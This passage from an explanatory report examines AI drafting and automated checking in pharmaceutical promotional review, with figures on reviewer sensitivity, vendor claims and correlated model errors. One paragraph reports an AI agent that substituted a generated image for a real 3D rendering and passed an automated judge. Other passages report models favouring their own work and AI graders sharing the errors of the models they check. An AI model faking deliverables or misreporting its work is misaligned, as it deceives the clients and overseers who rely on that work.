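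The rarity of errors can't explain this result, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. All 44 physicians had taken the course, and untrained ones might have done worse, so the trial doesn't show that the course was useless. The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14 points measure the harm of bad advice compared with good advice.

Reviewers might also learn from experience when to distrust a tool. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a treatment and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

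The classification did not predict how well the treatment worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the physicians gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

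In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the treatment, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians gave ratings of 67.6 and 47.2, so they accepted the false label and also believed that a useless treatment worked.

The problem arose partly because they collected biased evidence. They treated fewer "less sensitive" patients, so they saw fewer treated patients in that group recover. MLR reviewers can make the same mistake if they check a trusted tool's drafts lightly, because light checks find few errors and the tool then appears to deserve the trust.

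Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the invented disease. Every label came from the supposed AI, so the results do not separate trust in AI from trust in classifications generally. The same pattern had appeared in an earlier version with members of the public, who were not told that the classification was AI-based. The physicians also received a clear result after every decision, which MLR reviewers almost never do, even after approving a misleading email.

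### Editing is a poor measure of checking

Companies that adopt AI drafting often measure how much people edit the drafts, because software can track this easily. Few edits could mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it closely. A study at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, found signs of both.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of 100 hospital admissions written by the treating doctors with summaries of the same admissions written by an AI tool. Ten resident physicians spent ten minutes reading a patient's record, then three minutes improving each summary without being told which was which. On average, they changed 31.5% of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8% in the doctors' summaries.

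Eight senior physicians then compared the edited pairs, also without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI accounts as more complete. When they judged which account was freer of false statements, they saw no difference in 64.5% of 200 comparisons, preferred the human account in 26% and the AI account in 9.5%. Most of the preferences for the human account were slight, and the physicians attributed these largely to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

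The AI drafts needed less editing but ended up with somewhat more errors. William Small, the lead author, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*) that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct. But the residents did not know which texts came from a machine, so respect for machines cannot fully explain the extra errors unless the residents recognised the style. Fluent and complete prose may discourage checking, regardless of who or what wrote it. The AI drafts may also have started with more errors, since the researchers did not count errors before the editing.

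The tool combined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models by 2026, and it summarized summaries because a whole record was too long for them. Small and colleagues say that this method often put events in the wrong order and that newer models no longer need it. The flaw rate has probably fallen since, but the three-minute limit is still realistic for a busy reviewer.

Edits can also have little to do with errors. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) gathered 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians from one American hospital system. They used about 144,000 to train models and kept the rest to build tests. The Dartmouth researchers used a program to match each AI draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply that a clinician had written, and no clinician edited the drafts live.

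The program calculated how much of the draft the clinician could keep (P) and how much of the clinician's reply the draft already contained (R). It combined the two as follows:

score = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

In a test on 100 partly synthetic messages, the best commercial setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro with guidance on what good replies contain, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. A clinician would therefore have deleted four-fifths of its draft and still had to write more than half of the reply. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the average score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing, assuming that additions and deletions take equal effort.

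The model's result looks less poor beside the human comparison, in which one clinician's reply, used as a draft for another clinician, scored 0.24. Clinicians disagree so much about what to write that most of the predicted edits reflect preference. In MLR review, a file full of comments may likewise reflect three people's preferences in wording and give little indication of whether anyone checked the bleeding figures.

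The Dartmouth analysis also found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special guidance did so in 2%. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, says in C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". A busy clinician could easily send a confident assessment without noticing that it should have been a question.

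*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots rarely used the AI drafting function and needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. Clinicians who are free to ignore a draft may use only the ones they have time to correct, whereas an MLR reviewer must deal with every asset in her queue.

### When review removes most errors

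Human review can also work very well. O'Kane and colleagues cite speech-recognition figures in its favour from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). Zhou's team followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated at two American health organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

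| Version of the note | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of clinically significant errors, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. Together they removed 96%, compared with 33% in the experiment with patient messages.

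The transcriptionists had several advantages. Correcting text was their whole job, and they could compare it with a recording of what the doctor had said. The notes averaged nearly 38 errors each, so the transcriptionists had no reason to assume that the next one was clean. Many of the errors were also obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial".

The doctors received a much cleaner text than the transcriptionists had, and they removed only half of the remaining errors. Their text was closer to a modern AI draft, because it was fluent and most notes had no serious error. Carelessness can't fully explain the errors they missed, since errors that survive a first reader tend to be difficult ones. The share of errors that concerned clinical information rose from 15.8% to 26.9% after the transcriptionists' review.

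Reviewers missed omissions slightly more often than other errors. Missing words made up 34.7% of the errors in the software's version and 40.5% of those in the signed notes. In one note, the doctor had prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning only as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it, because the remaining text was a normal prescription for regular doses.

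Even people whose only task is to find errors miss some. In a sample of these notes, two researchers marked errors, and each missed about 22% of those the other found.

### How far the findings apply to MLR staff

MLR review has safeguards that the physicians in these experiments lacked. The stroke email comes with an annotation for each claim, so reviewers have something to compare it with, as the transcriptionists did. Raising objections is a normal part of a reviewer's job, while a doctor answering messages mainly wants to help the patient and clear her inbox. Three specialists also read the same draft.

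Several readers can make up for one reader's poor sensitivity. Suppose three readers each find a third of the errors, like the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment, and they miss errors independently. Together they would miss (2/3)³ of the errors, or about 30%, and find about 70%.

The three would probably do worse than that. Smooth wording can make all of them less careful, and an omission that one overlooks is likely to escape the others too. They also have different jobs, so if only the medical reviewer compares the headline with the trial, an error there gets one check even if all three read the file. Each may also relax because two others are reading. The signatory then sees a draft that three colleagues have already approved, which gives her a strong reason to expect no errors.

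In other respects MLR staff have a harder task than physicians. An MLR reviewer has to know the whole trial to recognise a misleading net impression, whereas a physician can recognise ketoacidosis from symptoms alone. The reviewer also has a brand manager waiting for an answer.

A drug company should therefore not use the percentages from these studies in its risk calculations. The causes behind them probably apply to MLR reviewers too, because researchers have found them among students, radiologists, general practitioners and airport officers, and there is no obvious reason MLR reviewers would differ. A company needs to measure how strongly these causes affect its own team.

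### Calculating how many errors escape

An escaped error is one that is still in the material at release. If each flawed asset contains one error, the expected number is:

escaped errors = assets × share flawed × (1 − sensitivity)

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 assets, 5% of which contain an error, and its reviewers find 70% of the errors. The reviewers miss 15 of the 50 flawed assets. If the company triples its output and nothing else changes, they miss 45.

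| Assets | Share flawed | Sensitivity | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 70% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 70% | 45 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 50% | 75 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 90% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 1.67% | 70% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 1.67% | 50% | 25 |

To keep the number of missed errors at 15, the company can raise reviewers' sensitivity from 70% to 90% or cut the share of flawed assets to a third of its former level. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to cut their miss rate by two-thirds while handling three times as many assets. If the extra work makes them hurry and sensitivity drops to 50%, they would miss 75 errors, five times the original number.

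A higher total of errors doesn't necessarily mean that each doctor sees more of them. In the first two rows of the table, 1.5% of assets go out with an error, so a cardiologist who reads ten emails a month is no worse off if the company sends the same number of emails and merely divides them among more versions. If tripling the assets means that doctors receive more emails, they also receive more errors. The company's legal exposure may grow with the total in either case, since any one asset can lead to a complaint.

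The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how errors cluster. If reviewers miss a misleading sentence in the core stroke email, the mistake can pass into all 180 versions at once. Other months may have no errors, and the average will look reassuring until another shared mistake occurs.

A company also can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss from the number they catch. If reviewers catch 35 flawed assets in 1,000, there could be 50 flawed assets and 70% sensitivity, with 15 missed, or 105 flawed assets and 33% sensitivity, with 70 missed.

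Better language models reduce the share of flawed drafts without any effort from reviewers, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Their attention may wander, and even an attentive reviewer has reason to become more lenient. Suppose a certain kind of odd phrase appears in 80% of flawed emails and 10% of sound ones. If 5% of emails are flawed, an email with that phrase has about a 30% chance of being flawed. If only 1% are flawed, the chance is about 7%. A reviewer who queries the phrase whenever the chance exceeds 20% would query it in the first case and pass it in the second.

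Psychologists call this a shift in criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses this shift by combining the results of earlier studies. A stricter criterion may be sensible when all mistakes are equally serious. In medicines promotion, however, a needless query takes a few minutes, while a missed error may mislead thousands of doctors, so reviewers should not require more evidence before raising a query just because drafts have improved.

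The drop in sensitivity is still unlikely to cancel the benefit of better drafts. At the miss rates in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people viewing 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and three of ten at 1% prevalence. Misses would become about 12 times rarer as targets became 50 times rarer. Likewise, if the company in the table cuts its flaw rate to 1.67% but sensitivity falls to 50%, 25 errors escape. That is well below 45, but more than the 15 a manager would expect if she assumed that sensitivity would not change.

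### Remedies for inattention

Warning people that AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment in which 175 university students classified images of invented tissue samples, found that a warning reduced how much participants absorbed an AI's bias. But the trained physicians in Pakistan had received 20 hours of much fuller instruction, and flawed recommendations still misled them. A general warning also doesn't help a reviewer identify which of the day's sixty emails needs her attention.

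A more specific warning might help reviewers catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw two prompts, or nudges. One showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. The other rated the recommendation for each case with a number and a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the rating.

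The physicians with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the trial's abstract. The benefit is probably real but could be very small. The trial tested both nudges together, so it does not show which one helped. The traffic light depends on other models flagging the error. If all three rate a relative risk without an absolute risk as acceptable, the reviewer sees a green light beside a misleading sentence and has even less reason to stop. In MLR review, this nudge may help reviewers catch errors that software can recognise, but may make them more likely to miss other errors.

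After its study, NYU Langone made AI summaries easier to check by linking every fact to the original clinical note, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Such links should help because people defer more to output that is hard to verify, and they probably help more than explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI's reasoning don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. MLR review already requires annotated references, so it has much of this benefit. But links do little to help reviewers catch omissions, because missing information has no link to check.

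Reviewers could instead record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Vinas and colleagues mention this design but did not test it; in their study, the AI label always came first. Before opening the draft of the stroke email, the medical reviewer would spend a few minutes with the trial paper and write down what a cardiologist needs to know: the absolute reduction in strokes, the increase in serious bleeding, and the kind of patients in the trial. Comparing the email with her list would make the missing bleeding figure much easier to notice than reading the fluent prose alone.

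The dictated notes worked similarly, because the doctor's own words were on the recording before the software produced any text. The main drawback is that each list takes ten minutes, so a reviewer could not make one for every asset. She can make one per trial and use it for all 180 versions of the email, though she would have to update it when new safety data appear. She should also write it herself, since a list from the model that drafted the email might leave out the same facts.

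Planting known errors most directly addresses the rarity of real ones. Airport screening systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and show the screener afterwards whether she caught them. Targets then appear more often, and the airport can measure how many its staff miss. An MLR team could do the same by altering emails to include errors such as a wrong dose, a population outside the label or a missing absolute risk.

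The evidence that planting improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only method that worked was adding bursts of trials with frequent targets, during which people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In MLR review, each false alarm sends an acceptable email back to the brand manager and then into the queue again. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted targets in a breast-screening task and found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

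Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring sensitivity, but a company has to plant enough of them. If reviewers find 14 of 20, their true sensitivity could be from about 46% to 88%. If they find 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. At 24 minutes each, reading 100 planted emails would take 40 hours, the whole weekly capacity of the review team in the earlier example, but the company could spread them over a year. It should count omissions separately from wrong numbers, because reviewers can have a good average and still miss every error of one type.

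Planting errors to test reviewers carries risks. A planted error that reaches doctors would be a serious failure, so the review system must make it impossible to release those files. The company should tell reviewers that it plants errors, even if it doesn't say where, or they may reasonably feel that it is trying to trap them. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. An altered dose in an otherwise ordinary email is a fair test only if real drafts contain similar mistakes, so the company should base the errors it plants on ones its own language model has made.

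Two independent readings can produce a similar estimate without planted errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors in a batch, a second finds 28 without seeing the first one's comments, and 21 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 21 of the second reviewer's 28 errors, a sensitivity of about 75%. If her 30 errors are about 75% of the total, the batch contains about 40, of which the two reviewers found 37. The estimate is too optimistic if some errors are hard for everyone to find, because neither list will include them. Planted omissions can reveal such errors, since the company knows where it put them.

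## Software that checks material before a person does

Software can check each draft before the reviewers open it, which adds a check without adding staff. This automated pre-check compares the draft with its references, the approved label and a list of rules, then flags possible errors for the reviewers. Several firms sell pre-checks to drug companies, and they promise far more than they have measured. Even a very sensitive program adds little to a sign-off if it misses the same errors as the person who signs.

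### The stroke email in a pre-check

The program first picks out the claims. It can split the main sentence of the stroke email into three claims: the trial lasted two years, it compared the tablet with a placebo, and the tablet group had half as many strokes. Siguru AI's tool for British material works this way, according to Datapharm's *How Medical, Legal and Regulatory (MLR) reviews can be cut* (2026). Datapharm sells access to the official product information that such tools need, so it benefits if they succeed.

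The program then compares each small claim with its reference. Siguru AI's tool can fetch open-access papers itself and flag a mismatch, such as a number in a graph that differs from the cited study. It also retrieves the current British label. If the label covers only adults with an irregular heartbeat and the email refers to "patients", the program should flag the missing restriction.

Next, the program applies fixed rules. For a British email, it checks for the prescribing information, the statement about reporting side effects, and the inverted black triangle that marks a medicine under additional monitoring. It can also check whether any of these disappear when a doctor opens the page on a phone. These checks are simple but still needed. According to Reuters Events, William McCully of Aithena told a 2026 conference that companies still release material with out-of-date prescribing information.

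Ordinary code suits these rules better than a language model because it gives the same answer every time for the same file. Abhi Basu argues in pharmaphorum that companies need this repeatability for checking claims too, since "the AI said it was fine" will not satisfy an FDA inspector. The system he sells would store each approved claim with its authorised wording and the misstatements writers are most likely to make. But Basu warns that a language model can overstate a benefit by changing a single adjective. Nobody can list every such change in advance, so a person or another model still has to judge what new wording means.

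Finally, the program attaches each objection to the words it concerns and to the source that contradicts them. In *This Digital Worker Automates MLR review for pharma content*, the company causaLens promises reviewers a "pre-screened, fully referenced submission" that leaves them more time for judgement.

The stroke sentence would pass the matching steps, because all three of its small claims agree with the trial paper. A rule that requires an absolute risk beside every relative risk would catch it. The omission of the extra bleeding from the email's main text, which mentions only the benefit, is harder to catch. If the prescribing information at the foot of the email lists bleeding as a side effect, the email satisfies a rule that safety information must be present.

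### How well a published system worked

In *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026) of the American bank Capital One describe a similar system in enough detail to show where errors get through. The software checks marketing emails against the bank's written requirements. One sample requirement is that an advertisement for an account with a temporarily waived fee must give the date when the fee starts.

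The first stage selects the requirements that might apply. The program converts the email and each of 460 requirements into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the requirements by how similar their numbers are to the email's. It keeps the top 50, which removes 89% of the comparisons. On average, those 50 included 89% of the relevant requirements. The other 11% never reach the second stage, so improving that stage cannot recover them. The true loss may be larger, because the researchers looked for relevant requirements only among the 100 that an earlier version of the same ranking model placed highest.

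In the second stage, a small language model reads the email alongside one requirement at a time, writes out its reasoning and labels the email as breaking the requirement or not. To create training examples, the researchers had a larger model rewrite clean emails so that they broke a chosen requirement with as few changes as possible. The larger model then removed the violation and explained both versions.

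The researchers trained some of the small models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a high reward. The best one was rewarded for using the right format and for giving explanations that resembled the larger model's, and it judged 66.5% of test cases correctly. When the reward also counted correct answers, accuracy was 61.1%, possibly because a model can learn more from an explanation than from "true" or "false".

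Half of the test cases contained a violation, so guessing would score 50%. The best model found 74% of the violations, and 64% of its flags were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 41% of the compliant cases. If the two stages miss violations independently, the whole system would find about 66% of them (0.89 × 0.74). A smaller model found 92% of the violations but also flagged about 92% of the compliant cases, so sensitivity means little without a count of false alarms.

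False alarms become a much bigger problem when violations are rare. If an email breaks only one of the 50 requirements that the first stage selects, the program would raise about 20 false alarms at the rate seen in the test. The rate might be lower for requirements that have little to do with the email, since the test used only relevant ones.

Current products should perform much better, because the Capital One models were tiny by 2026 standards. The emails with violations were synthetic, and a language model determined which answers were correct, so results on real material could differ. Purpura and colleagues intend the system to work under human supervision.

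### Targets and results at Veeva and Moderna

On 23 June 2026, Veeva announced that it had bought the MLR software maker Copli and renamed its product Falcon MLR. In the press release, Veeva (2026) says the product has the "potential to eliminate 70% or more" of manual MLR labour within five years, but warns that actual results could differ materially from its forward-looking statements. Veeva's *Modernize MLR with AI* gives the period as five years in one place and three to five in another, and adds a target of getting content to market up to 80% faster. Veeva does not state the baseline hours of manual work, so the 70% figure will be hard to check later.

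If Veeva met the target, a review team could handle three times the volume. The team in the earlier example has 40 hours a week and would need 96 to read 240 assets at 24 minutes each. Removing 70% of that work leaves about 29 hours, or seven minutes of human time per asset. That might be enough if the software only saves the reviewer from searching for the right table in a paper, but it is far too little if she has to decide for herself whether twelve claims are true.

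On the Falcon MLR product page, Veeva also gives results, which it attributes to customer data without naming a sample or method:

- Teams report that approval takes one week instead of three to five. Veeva presents this as 80% faster, which is correct for a team that started at five weeks. From three weeks, close to the 21-day average that Veeva gives elsewhere, the reduction is 67%.
- The average number of review cycles fell by 22%. If every cycle takes equal time, the same team can handle about 28% more assets. That would roughly absorb the 29% growth that Veeva reported for the United States in 2023, but not a tripling.
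- The software has "98% accuracy on critical issues". Veeva does not define accuracy. If 5% of assets contain a critical issue, a program that never flags anything is right about 95% of them.
- It finds an average of 1.3 additional compliance gaps on each page that reviewers had already approved.

If the last figure is true, a ten-page brochure would go out with 13 undetected problems. Human reviewers may miss that many, or they may have noticed most of those points and reasonably accepted them. Veeva does not say who decided that they were gaps.

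The AI that Veeva builds into PromoMats is separate from Falcon MLR, and Moderna was the first company to use it. Veeva's *7 Steps to Accelerating MLR* describes two programs. Quick Check Agent scans a draft before submission for problems like spelling mistakes and overstated efficacy, and Content Agent summarises documents and answers questions about them. The reviewer decides which suggestions to apply and remains accountable.

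Moderna wants its small MLR team to handle more content without new staff. Jason Benagh, its global marketing operations director, hopes for "an almost touch-free review process", according to pharmaphorum's *Accelerating the content lifecycle*, which Veeva supplied. Moderna plans to judge the software first by whether reviewers trust it, and later by time savings and accuracy. Neither account reports results on any of these measures. Moderna's agency, Wildtype, reports only "early signs" of better content and a more efficient process.

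### Aithena's comparison with human reviewers

Aithena has compared its software directly with human MLR reviewers. Hank Du presented the results at the 2026 conference where McCully also spoke:

| Measure | Aithena's software | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | about 95% | 70% |
| Worst-case sensitivity | 91% | 37% |
| Precision | lower (no figure) | higher (no figure) |

Du explained that people understand the context of an error, so a larger share of what they flag is really wrong. The human average of 70% is believable, as is the idea that software performs more evenly from day to day. But Aithena sells the software it tested, and the published account is a conference summary that Reuters Events wrote with generative AI. The summary does not give a sample size, describe the test material or identify who decided what counted as an error. The software would have had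 an advantage if Aithena chose the types of error that the software was built to find.

The interpretation of the worst-case figures depends heavily on how many errors each batch contained. Suppose each batch had 11 errors and a reviewer always had a 70% chance of finding each one. She would find four or fewer (about 36%) in roughly 2% of batches, so an experiment with 50 such batches would probably include at least one result that bad through luck alone. With 100 errors in each batch, luck would be a very poor explanation, and the 37% would indicate that some reviewers really do have bad days. The summary attributes the drop to high volume, but nothing it quotes from Du shows that the experiment varied the workload.

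Du also said that human reviewers using AI produce "the best quality of reviews". He may be right, but the account gives no sensitivity or precision figures for people and software working together, which is how companies would use the software.

Aithena's time savings also depend on whether the company counts waiting time. In an earlier talk, Du reported that pilots cut total review time by an average of 90%, or about 75 hours per asset. Reuters Events' *Break the approval bottleneck with AI accelerated content activation* explains that most of this came from removing the wait for a reviewer to pick up the file. Aithena estimates that it saves 61% of the time spent on the technical work of matching claims to evidence. If each claim takes five minutes to check without Aithena, a brochure with 200 claims would take 6.5 hours instead of nearly 17. That is still a large saving, but it would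 not justify cutting review staff by 90%, because most of the time saved in the pilots was waiting time rather than reviewers' work.

American companies have little official help in judging such figures. Cober, who spent eight years as a lead project manager in OPDP, said that the FDA has no guideline on using AI in promotion (RAPS, 2026).

### How many errors escape both

Aithena's averages are enough to work out what a combined review could achieve. In the earlier example, where 50 of 1,000 assets are flawed, human reviewers with 70% sensitivity miss 15 of the flawed assets, while software with 95% sensitivity misses 2.5 on average.

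If the reviewers and the software miss errors independently, the reviewers miss 30% of the 2.5 flawed assets, so 0.75 escape, or 1.5% of the 50. If automation bias leads reviewers to approve everything the software passes, all 2.5 escape, or 5%. Both counts are far below 15.

Most teams would probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of errors that two checkers both miss:

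share missed by both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the reviewers' miss rate (0.30), p₂ is the software's miss rate (0.05), and r is the correlation between their misses. When r is zero, the misses are independent. With these miss rates, r cannot exceed about 0.35, which it reaches when the reviewers miss everything the software misses.

| Correlation between misses | Share that escapes | Flawed assets released (of 50) |
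|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 3.5% | 1.75 |
| 0.35 | 5% | 2.5 |

The table assumes that reviewers accept every correct flag. If they wrongly dismiss one in ten, another 4.75 flawed assets get through. A team that also approves everything the software passes would then release 7.25 flawed assets, most of which the software had flagged. A company should therefore record which flags its reviewers dismiss and have someone check a sample.

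The order of work also matters. If the brand manager runs the pre-check herself and fixes whatever it flags before she submits, the reviewers receive 1,000 assets of which only 2.5, or one in 400, are flawed. People find a smaller share of errors when errors are that rare. The remaining errors are also ones the software cannot detect, so each arrives with a clean report. Reviewers who find 70% of errors in ordinary drafts may find far fewer of these. A company that plants errors to test its reviewers should include some that its software has missed.

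### The cost of false alarms

At 50% precision, half of the software's flags are false. It correctly flags 47.5 of the 50 flawed assets and wrongly flags the same number of sound ones. If a reviewer needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the false alarms take about four hours. Reading all 1,000 assets at 24 minutes each takes 400 hours, so the false alarms add only about 1% to the review time. Even if every false alarm led to a second full review, they would add 19 hours.

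Reviewers lose much more time if the software raises many flags per asset. Two false alarms on every asset would take 167 hours to dismiss, more than 40% of the original reading time. Reviewers would also learn that flags are usually wrong, and might start to dismiss the correct ones.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls as drafts improve, even if the software does not change. Suppose the software catches 95% of flawed assets and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If the share of flawed assets falls from 5% to 1%, precision falls from 50% to 16%, because the software now raises an average of 9.5 correct flags and 49.5 false ones per 1,000 assets. A manager who saw only the precision figure might think the software had deteriorated.

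### Why a second model can miss the first model's errors

A language model that checks an email written by another model may miss errors that it would also make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

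When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake.

Software companies often present a separate model as the solution. causaLens, for example, advertises that its software for checking campaigns after approval "never marks its own homework", because a separate model grades each check. A separate model probably helps somewhat, but Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing one from a different family helped surprisingly little. They compared how pairs drawn from 15 models judged the same true and false claims, reading the judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both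 models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the judgements were read another way. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn more from testing a pair than from checking who made the models.

A confident verdict offers little protection against error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the mistakes about which Jev, a specialised grading model, was most confident. The language models compared with Jev gave the same wrong verdict in 96% of these cases, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. Approval from three models may therefore be little more reliable than approval from one.

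Models can also favour their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a drug company lets one model both rewrite a claim and rate the result, a high rating may reflect only the model's bias towards its own style.

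A pre-check can also become less reliable when the company changes its writing model. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that decided whether a paying client would accept AI agents' freelance work. The researchers tuned it until it matched human judges on older models, then applied it to newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8% and human judges accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive image from an image generator instead of a real rendering of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file. Similarly, a model-written email can cite a real paper that does not support the claim, and a checker that never opens the paper will pass it. The company therefore needs to retest its pre-check whenever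 it changes the writing model.

These studies did not test medicines promotion, and most had models answer the same questions instead of reviewing each other's text. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors overlap more when one model reviews another's writing. If so, Aithena's 95% may be too high for model-written drafts. If the software found only 80% of the errors in these drafts and missed 10 of the 50 flawed assets, independent human reviewers would let three of those 10 through. Reviewers who approve whatever the software passes would release all 10, not far below the 15 that people miss without software.

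Automated checking can still help when the checker and the writer share blind spots. The Center for AI Safety also had a separate critic agent review each freelance project and return it for revision, which improved the work. A checker is most likely to help when it has information that the writer lacked. For the stroke email, that could be the full trial paper, or the list of essential facts that the medical reviewer wrote before she saw the draft. Software could then look for the missing bleeding figure by comparing the two texts, which it does well.

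A company can also expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can ask both models whether serious bleeding was more common with the tablet, and separately whether it was less common. The two statements can't both be true, so if both models accept both, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues found that this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. It misses the rest because both models consistently accept the false statement and reject its opposite.

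### Fixed rules and net impression

Software is already well suited to checking whether an email includes the current prescribing information. Judging the email's net impression is harder, because the program has to predict what a busy cardiologist will believe after reading all of it.

Rao and Callison-Burch provide indirect evidence on this difference. They compared AI judges with people on nine sets of material. Two sets used yes-or-no criteria, which resemble fixed rules, and seven mostly used graded scales, which require a broader judgement of, for example, the quality of an essay or a conversation. On all seven graded sets, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. A company that ran several models could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that they were right.

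The AI judges sometimes did better than people. On essays by language learners, the three language models matched the human score 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% for individual human raters. On long answers to general questions, they matched it 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the raters. But a crude rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched it 68% of the time, so the models may not have needed much judgement to do well. Essays and answers to general questions are also a loose substitute for promotional emails.

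Companies can turn parts of net impression into rules. A program can check whether the bleeding figures are in smaller type than the stroke figures, measure how much of the email discusses benefits, and flag a chart that exaggerates a small difference by cutting off its axis. Companies can add rules as regulators make new complaints. But an email can satisfy all of these rules and still mislead, for example by describing the bleeding in large type and then telling a reassuring story about one patient who had no problems.

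A language model could write down what a cardiologist would probably conclude about the tablet's benefits and harms from the email alone. The medical reviewer would then compare this summary with her own list of facts from the trial. If the summary includes a halving of strokes but omits bleeding, she would know to check how the email presents both. She would still make the final judgement, but none of the studies above tested this approach.

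A company should measure the software's sensitivity separately for each type of error, as it should for reviewers. Suppose 45 of the 50 flawed assets break a fixed rule and five give a misleading net impression. Software that finds 99% of the first group and 59% of the second has an overall sensitivity of 95%, the same as Aithena's. On average it misses 2.5 of the 50, and about two of those are emails that mislead even though every sentence is accurate.

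## Choosing what a person must read

If reviewers can't read every asset in full, even with software to help, the company has to decide how they spend their time. What their signatures cover depends on the method it chooses. It can sort assets by risk, build them from pre-approved parts, show reviewers only what software can't clear, or approve the system that writes the text instead of the text itself.

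### Sorting by risk

Charlie, Pfizer's generative AI platform for marketing, labels content red, yellow or green by risk to show the medical review team where to spend more time, according to Digiday's early 2024 article *With ‘Charlie,’ Pfizer is building a new generative AI platform*. A headline that Pfizer has used many times might need little attention. Approved wording in a new setting needs more, and a new claim needs the most. Bill Worple, a Pfizer vice-president, said the aim was to create three to five times as much content. The article gives no figure for how often the labels are right.

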